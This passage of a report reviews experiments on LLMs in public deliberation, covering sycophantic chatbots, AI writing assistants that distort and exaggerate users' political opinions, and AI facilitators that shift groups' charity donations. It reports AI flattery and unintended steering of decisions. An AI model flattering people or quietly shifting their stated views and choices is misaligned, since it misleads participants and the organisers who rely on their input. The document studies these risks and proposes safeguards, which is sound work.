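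*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) fits this explanation, since people have little reason to resist a chatbot that agrees with them. The chatbot in that experiment treated users' actions in a personal matter as justified. A warning label changed what people thought of the AI but not how much it influenced them. None of these studies compared a debate, autocomplete and flattery using the same topic and model, so the explanation is still a guess.

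Democratic Fine-Tuning's sympathetic GPT-4 interviewer was more like the flattering chatbot than the debating one, so a warning might have done little for the people it interviewed. But researchers had deliberately slanted the models in the experiments, while the pilot's interviewer had no instructions to favour a side. Its influence was probably weaker, though no experiment on the interview itself measured how much.

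The results support keeping the model out of the stage where people form their opinions. Organisers can collect written answers before any contact with the model, as Generative Social Choice did. This takes each participant a few minutes and preserves a record of what they thought beforehand, which their approval afterwards can't replace.

### Checking a model's version of one's own opinion

People may approve an inaccurate account of their views even if a model doesn't change those views. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this under favourable conditions in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026). In their main study, 1,501 UK adults each wrote at least 100 words on each of three political questions. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another version, based on the person's paragraph, their bullet points or just a rating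 of how much they agreed. The researchers asked people to edit this version until it reflected their opinion.

People made edits only 23 per cent of the time, and most were minor. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63 per cent of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written.

Strangers disagreed when the team had 10,017 of them rate the paragraphs without telling them that AI had written any. The table shows how the AI versions, with any edits the writers made, changed readers' impressions. The last column shows how acceptable writers said they would find each kind of change, with higher numbers meaning more acceptable.

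| Impression given by the AI version | Change on a 100-point scale | Acceptability to writers |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in political opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers approved texts that made them sound more extreme, although most said they didn't want that. The texts also made them sound more confident, less angry and better educated. A developer who relied on such texts would think the public has firmer opinions and milder emotions than it does.

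Readers' impressions also varied less from writer to writer on 22 of 29 measures when people wrote with AI than when the same people wrote alone. This strengthens the suspicion that the value cards in Democratic Fine-Tuning seemed to suit many situations partly because one model had written them all in the same style.

All three models distorted people's opinions in similar ways and by similar amounts. Checking one model's output against another's would therefore miss the distortion, as it would miss the neglect of minorities in summaries. The amount of input mattered more than the choice of model. The average distortion was about 10 points when the model was given only bullet points or a rating, but 5 or 6 when it was given the whole paragraph. An organiser can therefore reduce distortion by asking people to write more, which would take each person a few extra minutes.

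The team then tested a warning on 669 new writers. Some were told that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, and had to acknowledge this before editing and again before choosing a version. The warning made no reliable difference to how often they edited or which version they preferred. Either people couldn't find the problem even when they knew what to look for, or they cared more about sounding clear. Röttger and colleagues lean towards the second. They could have distinguished the two by planting an obvious error in some of the paragraphs and counting how many people corrected it.

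Röttger and colleagues also tried to reduce the distortion at its source. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly help. Using two reward models, trained on the readers' ratings, to pick the draft that changed the writer's position least worked better. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but people preferred the AI version in 49 per cent of cases, down from 59.

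That result should worry anyone who judges a process by participant satisfaction, because an organiser using that measure alone would have picked the less faithful of the two versions. Several of OpenAI's grantees reported high approval as a sign of success, but some of that approval may have been for good writing.

Participant review looks like a weak safeguard in Röttger and colleagues' study, but critiques improved the statements in the Habermas Machine's experiments. Participants in Röttger and colleagues' study reviewed a flattering version of their own opinion, while users of the Habermas Machine had more to object to because their statement also had to accommodate other people's opinions. Review probably works better for a group statement than for a personal one. It may also work better when people know their answers will have consequences, since they have little reason to edit carefully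 in an online survey.

A pilot could add a blind check like the one in this study. To get ten ratings for each of 50 value cards and the 50 interviews behind them, it would need 100 strangers reading ten texts each. These raters would catch a shift in tone or strength that the person interviewed had accepted, without adding to that person's work.

### A ratifying vote on AI-written text

None of these experiments tested how many errors are caught by a ratifying vote, in which new people accept or reject the finished rules. Röttger and colleagues' last study is relevant, though, because it measured how persuasive AI-assisted text is to people who took no part in writing it. Among 7,996 readers, AI-written paragraphs moved opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than paragraphs by people. The advantage was 2.9 points for the most distorted paragraphs and not significant for the least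 distorted.

New voters took no part in the earlier conversations, but they still read the model's prose. The effect is small compared with the majorities in Collective Dialogues' final votes, so it wouldn't have turned a rejected policy into a popular one, but it could matter for a clause close to a cut-off. Giving half the voters a plainly worded version written by a person would show whether the model's style increased support.

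### Facilitators that take part in the discussion

Limiting AI to facilitation seems safer, because the participants still make the decision. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 879 people and $7,200 of real donations. Groups of three spent five minutes discussing by text how to divide money between three charities, and then each member proposed a split. The more closely a group's members agreed, the more its choices counted towards the final donations.

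The first study, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. The second, with 675, used only Gemini. Each group had one discussion with a facilitator that mainly summarised, one with a facilitator that followed principles for preventing common problems such as premature agreement, and one with no facilitator.

The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points. In one respect this is more troubling than the slanted writing assistants, because the facilitators were meant to help the group agree, not to favour a charity. A facilitator can influence a decision just through what it mentions or repeats.

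The 5.5-point figure is probably an overestimate. The team looked for these shifts in an exploratory analysis of nine charities, and the largest of many estimates tends to exceed the real effect. The groups also had only five minutes, which may have given the facilitators unusual influence. All five researchers work at Google DeepMind, so the study isn't fully independent of the programmes, but they had little to gain from finding that their company's model steered people.

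The result counts against facilitation as a safeguard when the facilitator writes messages about the subject, as Rappler's did. It applies much less to the Stanford platform, which mostly manages turns and, in the Finnish experiment, shifted opinions about as much as human moderators did. "Facilitation only" is therefore too broad a rule. A better rule would limit the software to deciding who speaks and for how long, and require any prompts about the arguments to be published in advance.

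### Do people accept an AI in this role?

Parisi and colleagues' participants consistently preferred discussions with an AI facilitator, mainly because they said it made the discussion more inclusive. But neither their survey answers nor the transcripts showed that people had taken part more equally. Participants also trusted the process more in the same conditions where the facilitators had shifted the money. Those who cared more about the outcome were more likely to want a facilitator.

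By contrast, a single AI that wrote the policy alone was the least popular option in Anthis and colleagues' experiment. The two results are compatible because Parisi's groups still held the discussion and made the decision themselves, with the AI only helping, while the single AI replaced the discussion. People seem to accept an AI that assists them more readily than one that acts in their place.

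Both experiments surveyed people who had already agreed to join an online study, and Parisi's team paid its participants $15 an hour. These participants are likely to be more comfortable with AI than the people who would have to live with the results of a public process. Their preferences also can't establish whether people who took no part would accept a decision reached this way, which a survey of the general public would measure.

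Two standards from Revel and Pénigaud help to explain why acceptance isn't enough. Their "mirror criterion" requires that people can recognise themselves in an account of the collective will. Their "reflective criterion" adds that people should have considered their own aims alongside others' conflicting values. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study recognised themselves in paragraphs that exaggerated their opinions, so a text can meet the mirror criterion and still mislead everyone else. To measure acceptance more informatively, an organiser could tell participants how far the facilitator had moved the result, then ask whether they still trusted it.
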